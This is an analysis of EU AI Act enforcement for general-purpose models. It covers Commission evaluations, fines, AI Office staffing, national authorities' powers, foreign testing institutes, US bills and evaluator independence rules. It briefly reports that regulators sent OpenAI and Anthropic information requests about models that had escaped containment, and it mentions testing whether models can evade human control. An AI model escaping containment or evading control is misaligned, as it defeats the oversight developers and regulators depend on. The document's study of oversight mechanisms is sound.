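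CCIA Europe had also criticised the draft for ignoring the Act's cybersecurity requirements for authorities that handle sensitive information. The final regulation applies those requirements to appointed experts. The association wanted existing security protocols to be a strict condition of appointment, but the regulation does not go that far. The Commission must assess whether an expert has such protocols, or access to them, and the expert must commit to maintaining them.

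The regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation and, unlike the Code, suggests no number of days. The Commission decides the length case by case. Uuk had asked for a minimum that reflected a model's complexity and risk, with the option of an extension.

### Measures and binding commitments

After an evaluation, or in some cases without one, the Commission can request measures from the provider. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds:

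- measures to comply with Article 53, on documentation and copyright, or Article 54, on appointing a representative in the EU
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, where the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restriction of the model's availability, or its withdrawal or recall.

The measures are compulsory in practice, even though the Act calls them requests, because a provider that does not comply risks a fine.

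Under the second item, the Commission can't order a provider to reduce a serious risk solely because an outside auditor found it. It must first evaluate the model under Article 92. Oddly, Article 93 attaches no such condition to the most drastic measures. A withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate", although the Commission would struggle to show this without good technical evidence.

The provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the commitments address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases in which companies promise to change their behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement. A settlement would probably bring improvements faster than litigation. But Christoph warns that if the AI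 Office accepts vague assurances, providers will judge it accordingly.

#### Interim measures

In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. To do so, it must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that on first examination the provider appears to have broken the Act. There must also be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

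CCIA Europe wanted this power deleted, and its legal argument is the strongest in its submission. An implementing regulation can only fill in the details of the law it implements. The AI Act requires the Commission to set out arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, but does not mention interim measures against model providers. According to CCIA Europe, EU law allows such measures only for AI systems.

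The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model. However, the list of finable conduct includes ignoring a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures. A provider that ignored an interim order could argue that the Commission had no power to fine it, and the EU courts may eventually have to decide.

The association also complained that providers had no right to be heard before an interim order. The Act does give them some protection. Its preamble, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), extends the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance regulation to model providers where the Act's own rights do not go far enough, and Article 94 puts this into effect.

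Uuk supported interim measures because failures in a model can spread quickly to the many products built on it. Uuk also wanted the Commission to be able to order these measures during proceedings as well as before them, but the final text still refers only to the period before proceedings begin.

### From preliminary findings to a fine

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act's relevant provisions, fails to answer an information request properly, ignores a measure under Article 93, or fails to give access for an evaluation. The maximum fine in each case is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts 3% of turnover for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9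 billion.

The Commission can therefore fine a company as much for refusing an evaluation as for an infringement the evaluation might have revealed. When setting the amount, it considers any commitments the company made under the Code or Article 93.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply. The draft set a minimum of 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. A provider can request an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline. Its reply cannot exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. CCIA Europe asked for exceptions to the page limit but did not get them.

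The provider replies in writing. BSA wanted a right to an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, both of which exist in EU competition cases. Its request was reasonable, since a dispute over whether a test measured a dangerous ability might be easier to resolve with the experts in one room. The provider can still challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

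#### Who sees the evidence

After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance can see the unredacted file, and they may not share its contents with the provider. Internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel are not disclosed.

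Anyone, including an outside evaluator, who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for such proceedings agrees that the provider's side may get access to them under these rules. An evaluator can ask the Commission to protect confidential parts, but the Commission may disclose them if it finds an overriding interest. An evaluator that depends on the provider for future access to its models would have to weigh this before volunteering documents.

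The public has no comparable right. Uuk asked the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations and to let researchers and civil society groups submit evidence during proceedings. The final regulation provides for neither. The Commission could find a model safe or dangerous without publishing the tests behind that conclusion. The Code, by contrast, protects outside evaluators' right to publish their own tests.

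#### Time limits and reopened cases

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Each step in an investigation, such as an information request, restarts the five years. The overall limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends in court. CCIA Europe wanted such steps to pause the five-year period rather than restart it.

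If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case. It can reopen the case if, for instance, the provider breaks its commitments or the model's risks change significantly. The draft allowed this "at any time", but the final text drops those words. CCIA Europe had asked that reopening be limited to cases with significant new evidence, but the final text does not include that limit.

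Uuk also pointed out that the Act and the draft both mentioned periodic penalty payments, which build up for as long as a company fails to comply, but didn't specify when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be. The final regulation doesn't specify this either. The Commission may therefore be able to impose only one-off fines on a provider that keeps refusing access.

This process is unlikely to be quick. The closest precedent is the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Christoph, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties first applying to the largest platforms in August 2023. It later opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

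### How many people the AI Office has

These powers are useful only if the people who exercise them have the right skills. Checking a company's claims about its weights or internal testing takes engineers skilled enough to work for the company.

The AI Office had trouble filling its most important posts. Its AI safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models, had no permanent head from the Office's launch in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The post of lead scientific adviser was still empty then, but by the time enforcement began, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems (European Commission).

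The Office had more success hiring technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written before Delescluse's appointment, reported that the Office had hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds. The safety unit's recruits included people from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute.

Published figures for the number of staff do not quite agree:

- In November 2025, the Office planned to hire another 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.
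- In June 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. The source is Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.
- On 28 July 2026, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36.
- On 31 July 2026, McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

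The last three numbers are so close that they may refer to mostly the same people. If so, the 38 did not double the unit, and roughly 40 people were responsible for the most advanced models when enforcement began, well short of the 100 that the chairs of the Code of Practice recommended for the safety unit. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

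The unit's forty people could probably handle a few thorough evaluations at once with help, but they also have to read model reports, follow up on information requests and hold dialogues with providers. If tens of models entered the systemic-risk class, the unit would have only one or two people for each.

The Commission has already invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with one part of the contract devoted to testing AI agents, according to a Commission FAQ. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. The Commission will probably need outside specialists for most evaluations under Article 92, and many of the best already test the same companies' models under private agreements.

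## What national bodies can do

The Commission cannot pass much of this work to the member states. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose models (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). National authorities therefore cannot order a provider to open its model for testing, require the provider to reduce a systemic risk, or fine it for incomplete documentation.

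Providers must give national authorities their technical documentation on request, and artificialintelligenceact.eu describes a broad duty to cooperate with national authorities that are using their powers under the Act. But if a provider refuses, the authority cannot punish it and has to turn to the Commission.

National authorities keep power over AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. They can also use other laws, advise the Commission, and ask it to act.

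### Evaluating AI systems

Suppose a Spanish company sells a recruitment tool built on GPT-5, and the tool seems to reject older applicants. Under Article 79 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, Spain's market surveillance authority must evaluate the tool if it has sufficient reason to think the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the tool breaks the rules, the authority requires the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days.

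If the company fails to do so, the authority can ban the tool in Spain. It must then notify the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object. If one objects, the Commission decides. If none does, the ban counts as justified and the other national authorities must make sure suitable restrictions apply in their own markets, so a single national evaluation can lead to a product's removal from the whole EU.

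The ban would not affect GPT-5 itself. OpenAI might lose a customer, but it would have no duty to change the model, and other tools built on it could have the same fault.

For now, the authority would also have few rules to check the tool against. The Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Until then, national evaluations can cover only rules that already apply, such as the Act's bans on certain practices.

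### How the Digital Omnibus moved the line

The original Act already let the AI Office supervise a system whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it. Since 2 August 2026, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the Office alone has supervised two groups of systems:

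- systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider or by another company in the same group
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

National authorities remain responsible for some systems in the first group: those in products covered by their own EU safety laws, those for critical infrastructure or the courts, and some provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

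| Example | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, the model | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product | AI Office |
| A chatbot built into Instagram or Google Search | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that another company builds on GPT-5 | National market surveillance authority |
| A hospital's use of ChatGPT | National authority, for the hospital's own duties |
| A bank's own credit-scoring system | Usually the national financial supervisor |

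The preamble to the European Union's Omnibus justifies the change by citing the reach of these systems and the need for coherent supervision. This is a good argument, since 27 national authorities could otherwise reach different conclusions about ChatGPT. The drawback is that the AI Office, with about 140 staff, now supervises some of the most widely used software in Europe as well as the models behind it. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office but does not specify an amount. It lets the Office recover the full cost of its work from a company that has broken the rules on systems.

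The change also means, oddly, that a chatbot inside Instagram may come within a compulsory outside audit even though the AI Act requires no such audit of the model that runs it. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. According to the Omnibus preamble, these audits and the platforms' own risk assessments are the starting point for assessing AI systems built into a platform.

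#### What national authorities received in return

National authorities no longer have control over ChatGPT and similar products, but they gained some procedural rights. An authority with good reason to suspect that such a product breaks the Act can send the AI Office a reasoned request to assess the matter, and the Office must take "utmost account" of it. *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems and Mutual Assistance*, a copy of the amended Article 75, requires the Office to announce within four months that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. If it uses them, it must keep the national contact point informed of major developments.

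The Office must also warn a country's national authority before restricting a system on that country's market. When the provider of a high-risk system reports a serious incident to the Office, the Office passes the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

National staff can take part in the Office's investigations too. The Office can ask a national authority to inspect a company on its behalf in that authority's country. With the authority's agreement, the Office can also appoint national experts, auditors or investigative teams to help monitor compliance. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must assist, with the police if necessary.

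All of these arrangements concern AI systems. The articles on evaluating models contain nothing similar, so the Commission has no express power to send a national inspection team to examine a model such as GPT-5.

#### Stronger powers over systems than over models

When the Office investigates one of these systems, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and ask its staff for explanations. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates. For investigations of models, the Act mentions neither inspections nor interviews, and the rules on daily penalties are unclear.

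OpenAI provides both ChatGPT and the model inside it, so an inspection of the product could produce evidence about the model. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those purposes include enforcing the chapter on models. OpenAI would probably object that the Office was avoiding the stricter limits on model investigations, and the courts might have to settle the point. The power to inspect is also of limited use against companies whose engineers and records are mostly in California, because the Office can enter only premises in the EU.

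### Asking the Commission to investigate a model

Under Article 88, a market surveillance authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, including the power to evaluate it, where this is "necessary and proportionate" to help the authority with its own tasks. Those tasks concern AI systems, so the Spanish authority could ask the Commission to examine GPT-5 as part of its case about the recruitment tool. It would find it harder to justify a request based only on a general worry that GPT-5 could help someone build a weapon.

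Article 88 sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the Commission to explain a refusal. An authority concerned about both ChatGPT and its model would therefore do better to file its request about ChatGPT, where the four-month limit applies.

Only market surveillance authorities have the right to make these requests. A national testing institute that found something alarming in a model would have to persuade its country's authority to pass the finding on, or contact the Commission informally.

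### Obtaining information about a model

An authority that investigates a high-risk system may find that the problem comes from the underlying model. If the Spanish company's recruitment tool discriminates, the cause could be the company's instructions to GPT-5 or something GPT-5 learned in training. The company may not know which, and OpenAI may not want to help.

Under Article 75, the authority must first make "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. It can then send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must reply within 30 days. The Office, not the authority, decides which information is relevant to whether the system complies, and supplies it. The authority must keep the information confidential.

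This route gives the authority documents or answers about a model, but not access to test the model. An evaluator working for the authority could still test the recruitment tool and use the Office's information to interpret the results. The route covers only high-risk systems, so authorities will probably make little use of it before the rules for those systems apply in December 2027.

The same article also covers general-purpose systems that people can use directly for a high-risk purpose, such as a chatbot that an employer could use to rank job applicants. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the Act's requirements, they must cooperate with the AI Office "to carry out compliance evaluations". The Omnibus kept this provision without explaining how it fits with the Office's exclusive power over products like ChatGPT. The provision clearly makes sense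 for a chatbot that a company builds on someone else's model. For ChatGPT, the Office could argue that national authorities may assist but only the Office can decide.

### Advice through the AI Board

Member states can also give their views through the AI Board, which the AI Office must consult before it evaluates a model. The Board can advise on enforcing the rules on models and issue opinions at the Commission's request or on its own initiative. It also gives the Commission an opinion when the scientific panel raises an alert about a model, and member states can send the Board their views on the alert. If the Office then uses its powers, it must inform the Board of the measures it takes.

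The Board's advice does not bind the Commission. The AI Office has no vote on the Board, but it runs the secretariat and prepares the agenda. The Board is probably most useful to a government that already has evidence. A country whose institute has tested a model could present the results there before the Commission decides whether to open an evaluation, and could point out weaknesses in the planned tests.

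Countries that lack expertise in testing AI models can get outside help. Any member state can call on members of the scientific panel to support its enforcement work, though it may have to pay them the same rate as the Commission does. The Act also requires the Commission to designate EU testing support structures, which give national authorities technical or scientific advice on request. This help should matter most for small countries, which may struggle to hire even one specialist in testing language models.

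### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests a new AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, before the system goes on the market. The company and the authority agree on a plan in advance. Each member state must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, on its own or jointly with other countries.

A sandbox brings a national authority closer to a developer's testing than most of its other powers do, but companies choose whether to apply. Sandboxes are also designed for AI systems rather than the models beneath them. If a start-up built a medical adviser on Mistral's model and entered the French sandbox, the authority might learn much about how the model behaves in that product, but it would learn little about dangers unrelated to medicine.

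The Omnibus also lets the AI Office set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it alone supervises. If Mistral wanted to test its own chatbot in a sandbox, it would probably go to the Office, so national authorities are unlikely to have much contact with the leading developers through sandboxes.

Companies can also test high-risk systems on real users outside a sandbox. National authorities must then have the power to demand information and to inspect the test unannounced, remotely or on site. No national authority has a comparable legal right to examine someone else's evaluation of a general-purpose model.

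### Data protection law

A national data protection authority can investigate a model's developer under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, without relying on the AI Act. It can demand information, carry out data protection audits, enter premises, inspect equipment and ban a company from processing personal data. Under the Omnibus, authorities protecting fundamental rights keep the powers they have under other laws, including any power to request information directly from companies.

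Italy's data protection authority has shown how strong these powers can be. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks and restored it after giving users more information about how their data was used and more control over it. In January 2025 the authority took similar action against DeepSeek. Under the AI Act, no market surveillance authority could have taken such action against a general-purpose model.

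The GDPR limits what national data protection authorities can do in two ways. First, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base normally leads cross-border cases. Many large American technology companies have chosen Ireland, so the Irish authority handles much of the work and the others can do less on their own. Second, the law covers only personal data. An auditor working for a data protection authority could examine whether a model reveals people's medical histories, but not whether it can design a virus or evade human control.

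### National testing institutes in the EU

Legal powers are of little use without people who can test a model, and some governments have organised this expertise separately from enforcement. France opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. It brings together four public bodies, according to LNE (2025), one of the four:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
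- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and product testing.

INESIA is a partnership between existing bodies. It is neither a new legal entity nor a regulator, and its testing experience comes from its members. One of them, LNE, reports having carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in areas such as language processing, image processing and robotics. Much of this work predates general-purpose models, and experience with tasks such as checking whether a robot recognises an obstacle is poor preparation for testing whether a chatbot can plan a cyberattack.

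Spain instead created a supervisor, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA). Royal Decree 729/2023 approved the statute of AESIA, a public agency with its own legal personality and powers of inspection. Spain also started a pilot sandbox before the EU required one, and in 2025 selected 12 high-risk systems for it. The pilot gave Spanish officials practice in judging companies' documentation and tests for products, but not for the most advanced models.

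INESIA's members have more technical expertise and AESIA has more legal power, but neither can demand access to a closed model. They can test it as ordinary customers or reach an agreement with the provider. The Commission could also appoint a body like LNE as an independent expert under Article 92, if it met the requirements for expertise and independence from providers. This may be the most promising way for the EU's national institutes to take part in a formal model evaluation, and it would also help ease the Commission's shortage of specialists.

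### The British and American institutes

The government bodies with the most experience of testing advanced models are outside the EU and cannot require developers to submit models for testing. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that mainly develops technical standards. Both bodies test unreleased models when the developer agrees.

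These agreements can give the institutes the deeper access that Brundage and colleagues found in some government collaborations. The institutes offer companies benefits in return, such as staff who can work with classified information about weapons or hostile hackers. Institutes that test a model before release see it earlier than the AI Office usually does.

The institutes publish only part of what they learn. In December 2025 the British institute released its Frontier AI Trends Report, its first consolidated public analysis of the systems it had evaluated since November 2023, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the French law firm DDG. A report on trends helps governments understand how fast a danger is growing, but it is less useful to a customer or regulator who wants to know whether a particular model is safe. The institutes have also published results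 for individual models, including a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

The weakness of this arrangement became clear in 2026, when Anthropic did not give the British institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) notes that only a few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Lena accepts that the company may have made both decisions in good faith, but argues that regulators should be doing what is then left to the company's good faith. Lena is right, because the British institute could not delay the release, compel Anthropic to provide the model or even demand an explanation.

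CAISI also needs the developer's permission to test a closed model, but neither institute needs permission to test a model whose weights are public. A government can therefore examine an openly published Chinese model more freely than an unreleased American one. In September 2025, for example, CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and run itself.

CAISI's position in government is also less secure. Euronews' *Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt* (2026), a Hungarian-language article from November, reported that CAISI had no leader and was moving closer to the White House. CAISI depends on companies' trust, and a developer may be less willing to share a sensitive model if it doesn't know who will run the institute next year or suspects that political staff will see the results.

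In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for this voluntary testing to become compulsory before a model's launch, and for assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that Germany, Canada, Spain and Singapore were among the signatories but that the US, the UK, France and China were not. The call therefore lacks the support of the US and the UK, which have the most experienced institutes, and of China, which along with the US is home to most leading developers. It also goes further than current EU law on outside evaluation.

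### Proposals in the US Congress

The US government had also begun to move away from purely voluntary arrangements. President Trump started his second term by scrapping his predecessor's AI strategy, but by July 2026 his administration faced a deadline to set its own rules, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026). People who had designed the EU and British approaches told Axios that whatever the US government chose would be only a start.

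In early December 2026, members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish government evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in how far they would go beyond this:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
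- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

The SAFE AI Act would change the most for government testers, because it would give evaluators a legal right to be inside the company. The British institute and CAISI now see only what a company agrees to show them. Evaluators inside the company could notice a problem that nobody had planned to mention, and the company could no longer exclude them from a particular model because the timing was inconvenient.

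Under this arrangement, engineers may speak less openly to an official whose department can block their model than to a visiting scientist from CAISI. Government evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to share its outlook, a familiar problem in bank supervision. Neither risk is reason enough to prefer a system that a company can leave whenever it likes, but both are reasons to rotate staff and to separate technical advisers from the officials who decide on penalties.

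None of the three was law in December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. The draft had one Republican backer. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill would normally still need President Trump's signature.

### Hungary's proposal for a Frontier AI Safety Team

In October 2026, the Hungarian government proposed something similar for the EU in an informal discussion paper. Its Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) would be made up of EU experts. Zoltán Tanács, the science and technology minister, said on 1 December that the experts could join a company's work while it was developing and testing a model, carry out risk assessments and, if necessary, slow down or stop the development of a model they considered too risky, according to the Hungarian news site 444 (Bede, 2026).

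Tanács said that the EU had to move beyond studies and ministerial declarations. He noted that Amodei had just made similar suggestions in an essay, including using independent outside experts during development and testing, but he argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough. The suggestions are only partly comparable, because a developer that invites experts to examine its work has not agreed to let them stop it.

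The proposal would not return any power to national authorities. Tanács argued that Europe could act far more effectively together than as separate countries, so even a government that wants much stricter control is asking for it at EU level.

Martino Lena, who mentions the Hungarian plan, agrees that regulators need access but considers it only a first step. Lena thinks the AI Office depends too much on companies' own definitions of safety and of a conclusive test. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, the model sometimes refused a dangerous task. OpenAI cautiously assumed that the model could have done the task and counted each refusal as a success. This was defensible, but another company could count refusals as failures, which would make its model look safer. Lena wants the Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that it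 can compare the judgements they make.

This criticism applies especially to FAST, because an expert who can stop a model's development needs a standard for deciding when the model is too dangerous, and a list of companies' choices would not supply one. An expert who only watches a test doesn't need such a standard and can record how the company counted refusals, leaving the judgement to others.

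FAST would almost certainly need new legislation, because the AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market and gives the Commission no clear power to halt a model's development. Only the Commission can formally propose that legislation. FAST would also need dozens of people with skills the AI Office already struggles to recruit for.

Location is the hardest problem. Most of the developers FAST would want to watch train their models in the United States, where EU officials have no authority to enter a building or stop a training run. The EU could make access a condition of selling in Europe, and its market is large enough that many companies would probably accept. But a company could instead delay its European launch and keep developing the model at home.

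## Who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator

A European team like the one Hungary proposed would have to recruit from a small group of specialists, many of whom have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access. EU rules already have to deal with this problem, and they set a separate test for each of three roles: external evaluators working with a provider under the Code of Practice, members of the scientific panel, and independent experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. When the AI Office asked for advice on the first test in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), it excluded the requirements for the other two roles from the discussion.

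| | External evaluator (Code) | Panel member (Article 68) | Independent expert (Article 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The provider | The Commission | The Commission |
| Expertise | Knowledge of the risk and skill in testing models | PhD or equivalent experience, and a research record, in at least one of eight areas | The legal criteria for panel members |
| Money | Free from the provider's financial influence | Declares holdings above €10,000 or 5% of votes | Declares interests; the Commission considers shared resources |
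| Management ties | Free from the provider's managerial and operational influence | Not a provider's employee; declares roles from the past five years | The Commission considers shared ownership, governance, management and staff |
| Past contracts | No fixed period in the AI Office's summary of its proposal | Declares those from the past five years | The Commission considers contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months |
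| Security | Agreed with the provider | Signs a confidentiality declaration and follows EU rules on classified information | The Commission assesses security protocols before appointment |
| Provider's right to object | Not needed | None in the panel's rules | Can submit reasoned observations, but has no veto |

### Scoring external evaluators

The Code calls for external evaluators to be "adequately qualified" and independent, which leaves a lot to judgement. The AI Office hopes to make that judgement more predictable by scoring evaluators on both criteria. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. On 21 October, it published a report on the discussion and a summary, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

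The Office selected 20 organisations for the workshop, and experts from 19 took part. Applicants had nine days to respond to the call. They needed experience testing models for systemic risks, or a good record of publications on governing such tests. Many of the participants presumably run the kind of evaluations that the Office would score. They are the right people to ask which skills a good test requires, but they have an interest in how strict the rules on money will be.

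A qualified evaluator needs knowledge of the relevant field, such as virology or hacking, and the skills to evaluate a model. To count as independent, the evaluator must be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". A provider might have managerial influence if one of its executives sat on the evaluator's board, and operational influence if its engineers decided which tests to run.

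The Commission says the proposal got positive feedback, but that participants also raised concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in the report. Its replies give evaluators some idea of what it expects, but the standard isn't settled, because the Office describes the report as its current view and may revise it as the field develops.

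Financial independence is hard to define because almost every evaluator gets something from developers, whether a fee, computing credits or just access to an unreleased model. A yes-or-no rule could exclude most of the field if it were strict, and would exclude nobody if it were lenient. A score can reflect degrees of independence, but high expertise could then make up for poor independence, so that a brilliant team owned by the developer still got a respectable total. The Office could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each criterion.

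The Office says it aims to develop and communicate "(parts of)" the system, so it may keep some of the method private. This would make the scores harder to game, but an evaluator might not learn why it scored badly.

A company could still use an evaluator with a low score, but the Office would have a reason to give the results less weight. The Commission's summary also links the use of external evaluators to Article 55, which does not mention them. This is probably a hint that the Office also expects outside testing from companies that did not sign the Code.

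### The scientific panel

Article 68 of the AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to have relevant expertise, to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and to be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, and "proven scientific impact". The call lists eight areas of expertise, ranging from testing what models can do to measuring the computation used to train them.

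Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members of the scientific panel may not work for a provider during their two-year term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban has to be limited to such contracts, since anyone who pays for ChatGPT has a contract with a provider, but this limit also gives the Commission a good deal of discretion over which contracts count.

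Applicants must declare jobs, consultancy work, advisory roles, research funding and expert testimony from the past five years. They also declare current investments and any relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents. A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. If the Commission finds a conflict, it can reject the applicant, or appoint the person but exclude them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. It publishes members' declarations, although it asks search engines not to list them.

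The European Commission appointed 60 members in June 2026, the most the rules allow, and says most of them work in academia. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. The best-known member is probably Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. No country has more than three members, and 49 of the 60 are nationals of the EU, Iceland or Norway.

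Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, published before the selection, argued that the Commission should ignore nationality and that an effective panel needed people from independent evaluators. The national limits stayed, but the Commission appointed several such people. Adam Gleave runs the research organisation FAR.AI, Miles Brundage runs AVERI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research. Mantas Mazeika is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which announced his appointment (CAIS, 2026).

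The ban on contracts applies to members as individuals. If Apollo Research tests a developer's model under an agreement, the contract is Apollo's, not Hobbhahn's. The Commission could still keep Hobbhahn out of discussions about that developer. This seems better than barring everyone who works for an evaluator, which would remove most of the panel's members with recent experience of testing unreleased models. But such exclusions work only if the Commission applies them consistently.

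The work of the AI Act's scientific panel can now affect companies directly. In autumn 2026, its members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Members must also be independent of the Commission. They may not take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Yet in November the Commission's list of members still included Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The declaration form mostly covers ties to companies and other interested bodies, and is poorly suited to spotting this kind of tie.

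### Experts for the Commission's own evaluations

Independent experts under Article 92 must meet the same legal criteria as panel members, but the European Commission checks their independence differently. Under its 2026 implementing regulation, the Commission considers whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider. It also considers the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically excludes an expert.

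Twelve months is short compared with the five years that panel members must declare, but the words "at least" let the Commission look further back. Experts must also declare their interests, and if the Commission gives them the panel's form, it will learn about older contracts.

Only the provider whose model the Commission is evaluating has the right to object to an expert. The provider will probably object to someone who used to work for a competitor, but it has little reason to object to someone who is too friendly to it. The Commission therefore has to identify overly friendly experts itself.

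When the Commission appoints a panel member as an expert, it must check whether the appointment would compromise a task the member is already doing for the panel. If so, another member takes over that task. For example, a member appointed to evaluate a developer's model might have to stop drafting the panel's advice about that developer.

### How a paid evaluator would fare

A hypothetical company called Kestrel, with 15 staff in Copenhagen, tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Its director has a PhD in virology. A developer pays Kestrel €500,000, 40% of Kestrel's income that year, to test a new model. The fee does not depend on the result, neither company owns shares in the other, and Kestrel can publish its findings.

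Under the Code, the developer can probably use Kestrel. Kestrel should score well for expertise and management independence but badly for financial independence, because losing this client would severely harm it. The AI Office could reasonably accept the evaluation but be cautious about a favourable result, for instance by asking whether a second evaluator had confirmed it. If the developer had promised a bonus for a good result, the Office should reject Kestrel however skilled its staff are.

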